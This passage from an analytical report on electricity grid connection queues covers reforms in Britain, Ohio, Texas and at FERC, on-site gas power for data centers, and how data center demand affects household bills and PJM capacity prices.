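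An early place is therefore valuable even to a developer who may never build anything. As the queue gets longer, developers have more reason to apply early, so more of them do. NESO (2025), which operates Great Britain's electricity system, reports that the queue there grew tenfold in five years, to more than 700 GW of generation and storage. Some projects that were ready to build faced waits of up to ten years, according to NESO's *Connections Reform Results*.

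Removing weak projects shortens the queue, however, without adding any lines. Suppose a grid can connect 5 GW a year and has 100 GW in its queue, of which developers will build only 30 GW. Removing the other 70 GW shortens the queue by 70%, but the grid still connects 5 GW a year if a ready project was always available for the next opening. The yearly total rises only if the weak projects were holding capacity that others could have used or taking up engineers' time. The model of PJM's queue described earlier suggests that engineers' time matters, because faster studies in the model let more projects complete the process.

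In a November 2026 review commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, BloombergNEF rates each type of rule for connecting data centers on simplicity, burden on developers, speed and climate effects. Some rules are meant to improve the quality of applications, while others help operators process mature applications faster. BloombergNEF also covers non-firm connections and rules that reward data centers for bringing their own generation.

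### Readiness and need in Britain

A maturity requirement is a test that a project must pass to get or keep its place in the queue, such as showing that the developer has rights to the land. BloombergNEF finds that these tests are simple to introduce and easy for credible developers to pass, but that there is very little evidence on whether strict ones speed up connections.

Britain tried a similar idea, mainly on power plants and batteries, and added a test of national need. NESO and its partners assessed around 3,000 applications and announced the results in December 2025. To get a firm offer, a project needed land rights and had to fit the government's Clean Power 2030 plan, as the law firm Walker Morris explains in *New connections delivery pipeline explained*. NESO set separate limits for each technology, and the limits for batteries, solar farms and onshore wind also varied by zone.

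Some older projects were protected from the test of need. Knight Frank's *Connection reform update* (2025) lists those due to connect by the end of 2026, those with existing support contracts or regulatory approval, and those that applied for planning permission by 20 December 2024 and received it before the application window closed.

NESO then ordered the pipeline by when it had countersigned each project's contract, according to its *Queue Formation FAQs* (2025). An early contract now helps a project only if it passes the tests.

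Britain's queue had held about 722 GW of generation and storage, according to Energy-Storage.news' *‘Painful but necessary’ reforms see 153GW of battery storage projects cut* (2025). NESO kept 283 GW, assigning 132 GW to the period up to 2030 and 151 GW to the following five years. The 750 GW that Britain was reportedly aiming to remove was probably the amount under review, since it exceeds all the generation and storage in the queue.

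Some of the reduction may be temporary. NESO says more than 300 GW will not move forward "at this time", and developers can reapply in later rounds if there is room and their projects qualify.

The reform shortened the queue, but Britain hasn't yet shown that it can connect more capacity each year. Connecting 132 GW by the end of 2030 would take about 26 GW a year, and Britain had only about 111 GW of generation and storage connected in total when NESO announced the results. NESO wrote that the reform "isn't a silver bullet" and that Britain still needs thousands of kilometers of new lines and cables. Most of the protections for older projects secure a place in the pipeline but not a connection date.

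The new pipeline includes 99 GW of demand from large electricity users. BeBeez, a European business news site, reports that this part of the queue grew noticeably, mainly because of data centers and industry. Only about 13 GW of it can connect before 2030. Britain may therefore have cleared one queue while the queue for large users grew.

### Did Britain keep the wrong projects?

The main criticism of the results is that NESO kept too many batteries. It kept 83 GW, all with protected status, which is 62 GW more than the government's plan requires by 2035, according to PV Tech's *UK’s grid reform separates viable projects from zombies*. Another 153 GW of batteries lost priority or left the queue. A developer with a better site but no protection could therefore lose out to an older project that the system doesn't need.

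Ethical Power, a British energy developer, argues that the protections put planning status ahead of the needs of the system. NESO replies that the protections honored the time and money developers had already invested. That is a fair reason to protect projects close to construction, since investors would be reluctant to fund new ones if a rule change could wipe out years of work. But the protections also favor companies that were already in the queue.

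The consequences will last for years. NESO says it has no room for new batteries that lack protection unless more than 55 GW of those it kept drop out or the government raises the limit by as much. Some may well drop out, because so many batteries competing for the same business would reduce each other's income.

### Ranking applicants in Spain

Readiness tests don't help when too many projects are ready. If a substation has room for 300 MW and the operator receives good applications for 900 MW, the operator has to turn away 600 MW under any rule. A competitive process ranks the projects instead of taking them in order of arrival.

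BloombergNEF reports that Spain allocates grid access to data centers by ranking applications on sustainability criteria. German grid operators give more weight to maturity and technical readiness, while Singapore requires data centers to meet national strategic objectives. None of the three considers price, but the French power company EDF does in its tender for data center sites.

The choice of criteria affects how much of the capacity developers use. Germany's approach should favor projects that can start soon. A sustainability ranking could give the same capacity to a cleaner project that still needs financing, leaving the capacity unused in the meantime. That may be worth it for the climate, but it wouldn't speed up connections.

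The IEA suggests auctions as one way to direct scarce capacity to the projects that are most valuable and most likely to go ahead. In an auction based on price, large cloud companies could far outbid a steelworks because power is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Ranking projects by other criteria avoids this problem, but officials then have to decide which projects deserve the power.

BloombergNEF says competitive processes are only starting to emerge, so it is too early to credit those in Spain with shortening the queue or increasing connections. The 18% fall in Spain's advanced-stage renewable queue is not evidence of their effect, because it concerns power plants.

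### Payment commitments in Ohio

BloombergNEF finds stronger evidence for financial commitments, and its main example is AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power. The utility had stopped accepting new data centers after 50 customers asked for a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*.

In July 2025 Ohio's regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered new terms for data centers. The law firm Vorys reports in *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff* that the case took 14 months and that the order also required AEP Ohio to end its moratorium. Data centers now face higher upfront costs and a minimum charge based on 85% of the demand they sign up for, so a customer that signs up for 500 MW would pay for at least 425 MW even if it used much less.

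| Stage | Capacity | What developers had done |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | more than 30 GW | expressed interest |
| Summer 2025 | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | asked for a formal study |
| February 2026 | 5.64 GW | signed a service agreement |

The figures for the later stages come from a letter AEP Ohio sent to the regulator, which New Project Media describes in *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. BloombergNEF reports the drop to 13 GW, and McKinsey reports the full drop of about 81%, to 5.64 GW. Each step removed about 57% of the remaining capacity.

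The developer described earlier wanted one 500 MW data center and applied to four utilities. With refundable deposits of $1 million each, the three unwanted applications cost almost nothing. If all four utilities had Ohio's terms, signing with each would commit the developer to pay for 1,700 MW, so it would sign only one agreement, though it might still ask for several studies.

However, the 81% overstates how much firm demand disappeared, because it compares early interest with signed contracts. Manufacturers challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court say AEP Ohio never gave regulators concrete evidence for the 30 GW, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Some developers may also have moved their requests to other states, which would shorten Ohio's list but not the national one.

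The tariff's effect on connections is still unknown. Developers expect the 5.64 GW to be in service by 2030, so it is too early to tell from the signed agreements how much the utility will connect. The agreements are at least progress after a moratorium, but the regulator approved the tariff and ended the moratorium in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

### Who objected to the tariff?

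The regulator chose the plan with stricter upfront costs over one that data centers supported. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, was "very disappointed" with the decision, according to the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2025). The manufacturers objected more broadly that a utility shouldn't be able to single out one industry.

Payment commitments could also favor large companies, since Google can guarantee years of payments more easily than a small developer without a tenant. Yet Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the settlement. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs to households. The office represents residential customers and supported the settlement, so it isn't neutral, but someone still has to pay for a substation if the data center it was built for never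 opens.

The manufacturers also said that the 13 GW forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high and would drive up the cost of securing power plants, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. AEP Ohio's letter, sent within days of that report, suggests they were right to be skeptical, because even after subtracting 3.3 GW, the forecast would have been well above the 5.64 GW that developers had signed for.

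### Studying projects together in Texas

Suppose ten developers each want 200 MW in an area with 1,000 MW to spare. If engineers study them one at a time, the first five use up the capacity and the sixth needs a new line. If the third developer then withdraws, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for all seven behind it. In a group study, they can divide the capacity and plan the upgrades for all ten at once.

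Texas had good reason to try this for large loads. ERCOT had designed its rules to handle 40 to 50 at a time but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* shows that most requests were still at an early stage in April 2026.

| Status of Texas large loads, April 2026 | Capacity |
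|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW |
| Met the relevant planning requirements | 22 GW |
| Approved to switch on but not yet operating | 3.2 GW |
| Operating | 5.9 GW |
| **Total** | **445.8 GW** |

State regulators approved the first group study, Batch Zero, in June 2026. ERCOT (2026) says the study covers qualified projects of 75 MW or more and is the first of its kind for large users at any US grid operator.

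ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026) describes a process in which ERCOT decides which projects qualify, studies them together and allocates capacity. Developers then have to make a formal commitment. ERCOT repeats the study with only the remaining projects before it produces a transmission plan, so the plan shouldn't include lines for projects that have already dropped out.

A developer may at first get only part of the capacity it requests. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives the example of a project that asks for 500 MW by 2028 and is offered 100 MW until new lines are ready.

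In Batch Zero, many projects with earlier studies keep the capacity assigned in those studies, while newer projects share what the grid can still support, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). As in Britain, this takes account of work already done but preserves part of the advantage of applying early.

Most applicants also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July (Soos, 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). That comes to $25 million for a 500 MW data center, or $100 million for a developer keeping four such sites on the list. If the Texas list shrinks, the security payments may have done more to shorten it than the group study.

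### No results from Batch Zero yet

BloombergNEF finds no evidence yet that Batch Zero has had a positive impact. The list of requests grew from about 438 GW in June to 474 GW in August, though most of those projects were outside Batch Zero. Of the 1,800 projects waiting for a connection, ERCOT was checking about 300 for Batch Zero, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

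The governor's audit has made the process even harder to judge. ERCOT missed its August deadline for classifying projects and instead issued conditional classifications on 3 September, as the law firm Baker Botts reports in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). Developers who disagreed had three business days to respond, a deadline that is easier to meet for a company with a large legal team.

BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT's Chad Seely told state regulators that the operator had planned similar checks for later in Batch Zero and moved them up at the governor's request, Inside Climate News reports.

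In June, ERCOT expected to publish the final transmission plan in fall 2027. New lines would take longer, so any increase in yearly connections before then would have to come mostly from existing capacity.

### US federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adopted group studies for power plants and batteries in 2023, along with the deposit and land requirements described earlier. Its rules don't cover most of Texas, which has a largely separate grid.

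US queues for power plants and batteries have since shortened, and studies appear to be getting faster. But last year's withdrawals also reflected changes in tax law, and most of the plants that opened in 2025 had applied well before the 2023 rules. It will take several more years to see whether those rules increase the amount of capacity that opens.

Group studies can also fall behind. In November 2026, FERC approved a faster study process for older groups in MISO's queue, which contain about 125 GW of generation and storage. MISO said these groups would otherwise have been delayed (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

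Federal rules for large loads are much less settled. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) that the orders did not themselves change the operators' rules. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), analysts say this cautious approach protects FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority.

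In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have cut power to large loads without matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's proposal is the most ambitious and would study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

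A joint study could avoid some upgrades. In the valley example, the 150 MW solar farm needed a $60 million line because the valley would send out 600 MW on a windy, sunny day and a single line can carry 500 MW. If a 150 MW data center also opened there and ran at full power, the valley would send out 450 MW. Engineers who studied the solar farm alone would bill its developer for a line that the valley might not need. Engineers who studied both projects would still have to plan for the data center shutting down, perhaps by requiring the solar farm to cut its output when that happened.

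PJM's plan could therefore let more projects connect, as well as speed up the paperwork. But it is still a proposal, and PJM would have to show that it can finish such a complicated study in a year.

### Sending projects where the grid has room

BloombergNEF's review also covers special economic zones, where authorities speed up permits for data centers near spare grid capacity. A project that needs no major upgrade can avoid the long wait for new lines, so these zones could increase yearly connections without faster grid construction.

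Britain's reform uses zones to limit which power plants can connect to the grid. Some zones still have room for solar farms, and NESO plans to accept new onshore wind projects in England and Wales. In Scotland, which already has more than its target, only wind projects with special protections can enter the next round. NESO published the limits too recently for anyone to know whether developers will change their plans.

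Data centers may need a different map of grid capacity from the one used for wind and solar farms. A zone that is full for new wind farms could suit a data center, which would consume power that the lines would otherwise have to carry away. But a zone with room for more solar farms may have no spare supply after dark.

Developers also choose sites for reasons other than power, including fast internet connections, taxes and land. They have announced far more data centers around Virginia than EPRI's model would place there. Faster permits elsewhere would have to outweigh whatever makes Virginia attractive. A successful zone could fill quickly, since a single 1 GW campus might use all the spare capacity that attracted it.

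## What do data centers do instead of waiting, and who pays?

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are building power plants beside their data centers, and most of these plants burn natural gas. The electricity costs more than grid power, but an AI company loses far more money if its computers sit idle while it waits. When data centers connect to the grid, other customers often pay part of the cost through their bills.

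### Gas, fuel cells, batteries and solar panels

On-site power can replace a grid connection, add to one, or serve as a bridge until one is ready.

| Option | Speed | Cost | Reliability | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | about three years or more for a new order | $1,450–2,500 per kilowatt | each unit available 85–95% of the year | turbine supply, pipelines, air permits |
| Gas engines | often sooner than large turbines | usually high per kilowatt | one failure removes little power | noise, air permits, pipelines |
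| Fuel cells | don't need a turbine | usually more than turbines | many small modules | pipelines, price |
| Batteries | quick to install | added to the cost of generation | respond almost instantly | run out within hours |
| Solar with batteries | quick to build | cheap by day, expensive around the clock | weak in long cloudy spells | land |

Turbine manufacturers' order books are full for the next three years, according to Rystad Energy. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that some buyers wait five years or more. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, but only around a tenth of that was clearly meant to power data centers directly. Data center developers are therefore competing with utilities for the same machines.

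Many developers use smaller equipment. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) describes some that use truck-mounted gas generators, or turbines designed for aircraft and warships. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, which helps where noise and air pollution rules are strict. They still need a gas supply, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

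Batteries can cover jumps in demand that are too fast for turbines. The IEA cites a block of AI computers whose demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical 50 MW turbine based on an aircraft engine can raise its output by about 25 MW a minute, so it would need almost a minute to catch up.

Solar power has played an extremely limited role so far, according to BloombergNEF, because it takes up a lot of land and can't produce on demand. A 1 GW data center would need 4 GW of solar panels to match its annual use, and these would cover 80 square kilometers, assuming two hectares per megawatt. The site would also need batteries holding more than 11 gigawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour winter night, and another power source for a cloudy week.

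### Why 1 GW of turbines isn't enough

Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Even a weak grid in a rich country fails for only 5 to 10 hours a year, and batteries and backup generators can cover that. A single gas turbine is out of service for 5 to 15% of the year.

Suppose a 1 GW data center has no grid connection and buys 100 MW turbines, each of which works 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the odds that at least ten are working are:

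| Turbines | Share of the year with full power | Time without full power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 5,700 hours |
| 14 | 99.1% | 81 hours |
| 17 | 99.99% | 55 minutes |
| 19 | 99.9996% | 2 minutes |

The IEA similarly estimates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more of turbines. Smaller turbines reduce the spare capacity needed, but they cost more per kilowatt. Spares don't help if the only gas pipeline fails, because every turbine stops at once, so the developer may need a second pipeline or a stock of liquid fuel.

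These spares are the main reason on-site power is expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour with turbines that work 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. In Europe, where gas costs more, on-site power costs $190 to $300. This helps explain why almost all of these projects are in the United States.

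### Is opening two years earlier worth it?

Take a 1 GW data center that could open now with its own gas plant, or in two years with a grid connection. The comparison rests on four assumptions:

- The site averages 80% of full draw and uses 7 TWh a year.
- Grid power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and on-site power $220, the widest gap in the IEA's US figures.
- The buildings and computers cost $6.7 billion a year, in proportion to the Stargate campus in Texas.
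- The site earns $10 billion a year. This is the least certain number, chosen so that the site makes a profit.

| Choice | Loss or extra cost over two years |
|---|---|
| On-site power, with the plant used for its normal life | $2.2 billion |
| On-site power, with the plant worthless after two years | about $6 billion |
| Waiting, with the computers already bought | $20 billion in revenue |
| Waiting, with all spending on the site postponed | $5.8 billion in profit |

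The second row is a deliberately pessimistic estimate, based on 2.5 GW of turbines that cost $2,500 per kilowatt and have no resale value, even though turbines are in short supply.

On-site power is clearly worth it for a company that already has its computers, and would be even if the site earned only a quarter of the assumed revenue. The choice is much closer for a company that can postpone everything, including buying the computers, because waiting costs it only the profit. If that company also had to scrap the power plant after two years, waiting would be slightly better.

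The comparison also assumes that the gas plant is ready two years before the grid. A developer who orders a large turbine today could easily get the grid connection first. The head start mostly goes to companies that reserved turbines early or can use smaller machines.

### How much is running?

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counts more than 100 gas plants planned for US data centers, with a combined capacity of over 115 GW. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's figures as 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. According to Thomas, operating capacity has nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction has roughly quadrupled. Thomas also reports that Anthropic has become one of the largest buyers.

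BloombergNEF's count is higher, at 181 GW worldwide and 165 GW in the United States. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that the total isn't a forecast. The plans have the same weakness as connection requests, since announcing a gas plant costs much less than building one.

The IEA used satellite images to check 63 planned sites with a combined 50 GW. In February 2026, construction hadn't started on 75% of that capacity, and only about 5% was complete. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, enough to supply 9 to 20 GW of data centers after allowing for spares. But Cleanview counts almost 21 GW of plants already operating or under construction in the United States alone. If most of them open, the lower half of the IEA's range will be too low.

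Even so, the IEA expects on-site projects to cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in US data center capacity to 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects developers to provide their own power at well over half of new US sites from 2028. The forecasts measure slightly different things, but they can't both be right about how common on-site power will be. Cleanview's construction figures suggest the IEA is too cautious, though 21 GW is still far short of half.

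Many power industry leaders expect the change to last. In a 2025 McKinsey survey of these leaders, 65% expected some form of on-site power, and nearly 60% expected permanent on-site generation by 2030, even where the grid becomes available. Of those planning on-site power, 64% expected to rely on gas. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of gigawatts, and "some form" of on-site power can mean anything from a battery to a full power plant.

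### Bringing a power plant to the grid

A data center can also get connected sooner by adding a new power plant to the grid. Under bring-your-own-generation rules, the developer pays for enough new supply to offset its demand, and the grid operator connects it faster in return. The data center can still draw power from the rest of the grid when its plant breaks down, so it doesn't need seven spare turbines.

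The rules differ on what kind of power qualifies. BloombergNEF finds that in many US regions a developer can just invest in a new gas plant. Ireland's rules will probably also lead to new gas plants, but developers there must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. A 100 MW data center that draws 80 MW on average would use 0.7 TWh a year, so its developer would have to add about 0.56 TWh of annual renewable generation. Because the match is annual, the data center could still run on gas on a windless winter night.

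Arshad reports that some US states now require data centers to bring their own power, starting with Delaware in August 2026. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, wants a similar rule across the region. New data centers would either bring generation or have PJM buy power for them separately through 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media.

These rules do little to relieve a shortage of wires, so they work best when the new plant can use an existing grid connection, such as one at a closed coal plant.

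### Emissions, and temporary plants that stay

BloombergNEF estimates that the gas plants developers have announced at US data centers would emit 345 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if all of them were built and run. That is more than 20% of the roughly 1.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide the US power sector emits, but BloombergNEF also estimates that the plants would add the equivalent of 10% of the sector's 2025 emissions. The 10% is probably the increase over what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers.

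On-site gas plants emit more than the grid partly because nuclear and renewable plants supply about 40% of US electricity. Few of the planned sites will use combined-cycle plants, which capture waste heat to produce more electricity from the same gas.

Actual emissions will probably be much lower than BloombergNEF's total, since developers won't build every planned project. At the same emissions per gigawatt, the IEA's 15 to 27 GW would emit about 31 to 56 million tons a year. A few very large projects could push emissions above that range. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, reports that a handful of them would together emit more than 100 million tons a year.

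BloombergNEF is more worried about how long the plants will run. Many developers describe them as a stopgap until they get a grid connection, but by then they will already have paid for the turbines. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units and a turbine efficiency of 40%, as the IEA assumes, fuel costs about $34 per megawatt-hour. Grid power costs at least $60. Although the plant was an expensive choice to build, running it is then cheaper than buying grid power, so the owner has little reason to switch it off.

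The owner could instead keep the plant as a backup and run it only when the grid is short of power. This would cut emissions and could let the data center accept a non-firm connection. Whether owners do this depends on gas prices, permits and utility charges, but McKinsey's survey suggests many companies already plan to keep generating.

### How grid upgrades reach household bills

Where utilities charge all their customers for upgrades deeper in the network, households can end up paying for those that a data center made necessary.

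A new customer also shares the cost of the existing network, so it can raise or lower other customers' bills. For example, a hypothetical utility has to recover $500 million a year in network costs from customers who use 10 TWh, and a data center applies to use another 3 TWh. The utility charges everyone, including the data center, the same rate per megawatt-hour.

| Case | Yearly network cost | Electricity sold | Charge per megawatt-hour |
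|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 million | 10 TWh | $50 |
| Data center needs small upgrades | $560 million | 13 TWh | $43 |
| Data center needs large upgrades | $750 million | 13 TWh | $58 |
| Utility makes small upgrades, data center never opens | $560 million | 10 TWh | $56 |

Bills fall if the upgrades cost less than the $150 million a year the data center would pay at the old rate. The last row shows why Ohio made data centers commit to a minimum payment.

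Data centers seem to have paid much less than their upgrades cost. Arshad reports that Cornell researchers Feng and You found that data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth across four grids in 2025. Lower-income and rural households bore the heaviest burden.

Federal regulators haven't settled who should pay. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM on large loads didn't address the cost of network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

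### PJM's capacity prices

Households in the mid-Atlantic also pay for data centers through PJM's auctions for future generating capacity. Every plant that wins gets the same price, so a small increase in demand can raise the payment to all of them. Electricity suppliers pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
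| 2024–2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028–2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

These figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which covers the auction held in July 2026. Suppliers that own power plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on all their demand, so the total cost to customers is lower than the figures in the last column.

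If the supplier passes on the full price, a household that uses 3 kW in the busiest hours pays about $32 a year when the price is $28.92 and $356 when it is $325, a difference of $27 a month. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20% in 2025. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the state's utility regulator, attributes the increase partly to these auctions.

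The high prices have brought little new supply. The July auction secured only 525 MW from new and expanded plants, and PJM was still 6.8 GW short of its target. A price cap kept the cost from going higher. When PJM simulated the same auction without the cap, the total cost was $29.7 billion, for only 77 MW more capacity. Plants take years to build, and Lahvis and colleagues conclude that a price guaranteed for a single year isn't enough to persuade investors to build them.

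### How much of this is due to data centers?

PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or 38%, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total, or 46%, according to BTW Media. The monitor calculates this by comparing each auction with a version that leaves out data center demand. That demand includes forecast as well as existing data centers, so customers are already paying for some that don't exist yet.

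Some of those may never be built. PJM had planned a separate purchase of 6,800 MW of power to fill its shortfall, but it may need as little as 630 MW now that utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

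SemiAnalysis blames PJM itself. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. The IEA also points to supply-side causes, including slow connection queues and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit in the auction.

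Both explanations can be true. When supply is tight, removing either the data centers or the modeling errors would lower the price sharply, so both can account for much of the same cost. The estimates therefore can't be added together or used to work out who is to blame for what remains.

Capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost of electricity. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale costs in PJM rose 46% in the first part of 2026, to $56.7 billion, and that data centers made up 9% of the total. Their share was about $5.1 billion, while the total rose by nearly $18 billion. If the 9% captures their whole effect, data centers account for less than a third of the increase.

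### Can data centers lower bills?

Utilities and technology companies argue that large new customers make electricity cheaper by sharing fixed costs, as in the second row of the invented example. The IEA says the owners' and networks' capital costs usually make up 40 to 60% of a power system's total cost. A data center that draws power steadily helps pay for equipment that would otherwise sit idle at night.

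The IEA compared electricity prices and demand from 2019 to 2024 in US states, EU countries and parts of Asia, and found only a weak relationship. US states where demand grew faster generally didn't see larger price increases. In Texas, another hub of data center growth, prices for power to be delivered through 2030 were fairly flat in March 2026, so traders expected supply to keep up.

However, the comparison ends before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in 2025, and it doesn't separate the effect of demand from the effects of fuel prices or taxes. State averages can also hide large increases near a group of data centers. The comparison is good evidence that growing demand doesn't always raise prices, but weak evidence about what happens when a grid runs short of power.

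The result depends mostly on how much spare capacity a grid has and whether data centers use what they reserve. According to the IEA, large cloud companies' data centers use about 75% of their connection capacity on average, while smaller ones that rent space to several customers use 57%. If a utility builds for the full amount, the unused part still costs money.

On-site power doesn't necessarily protect households from higher bills. A data center that leaves the grid, or never joins, doesn't help pay for it. If it signs a contract for the output of an existing power plant next door, other customers lose that supply and may have to buy more expensive power.

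### Opposition at the ballot box

Arshad reports that US voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, as did 70% of those under 30. Higher electricity bills were one of the main complaints.

Local opposition was already delaying projects before the vote. McKinsey counts 4 GW of data centers that developers postponed in the first quarter of 2026 because of community action, about an eighth of the power capacity it says US data center construction requires each year. An on-site gas plant can let a developer bypass the connection queue, but it also brings noise and air pollution to neighbors who may already have reasons to vote against the project.
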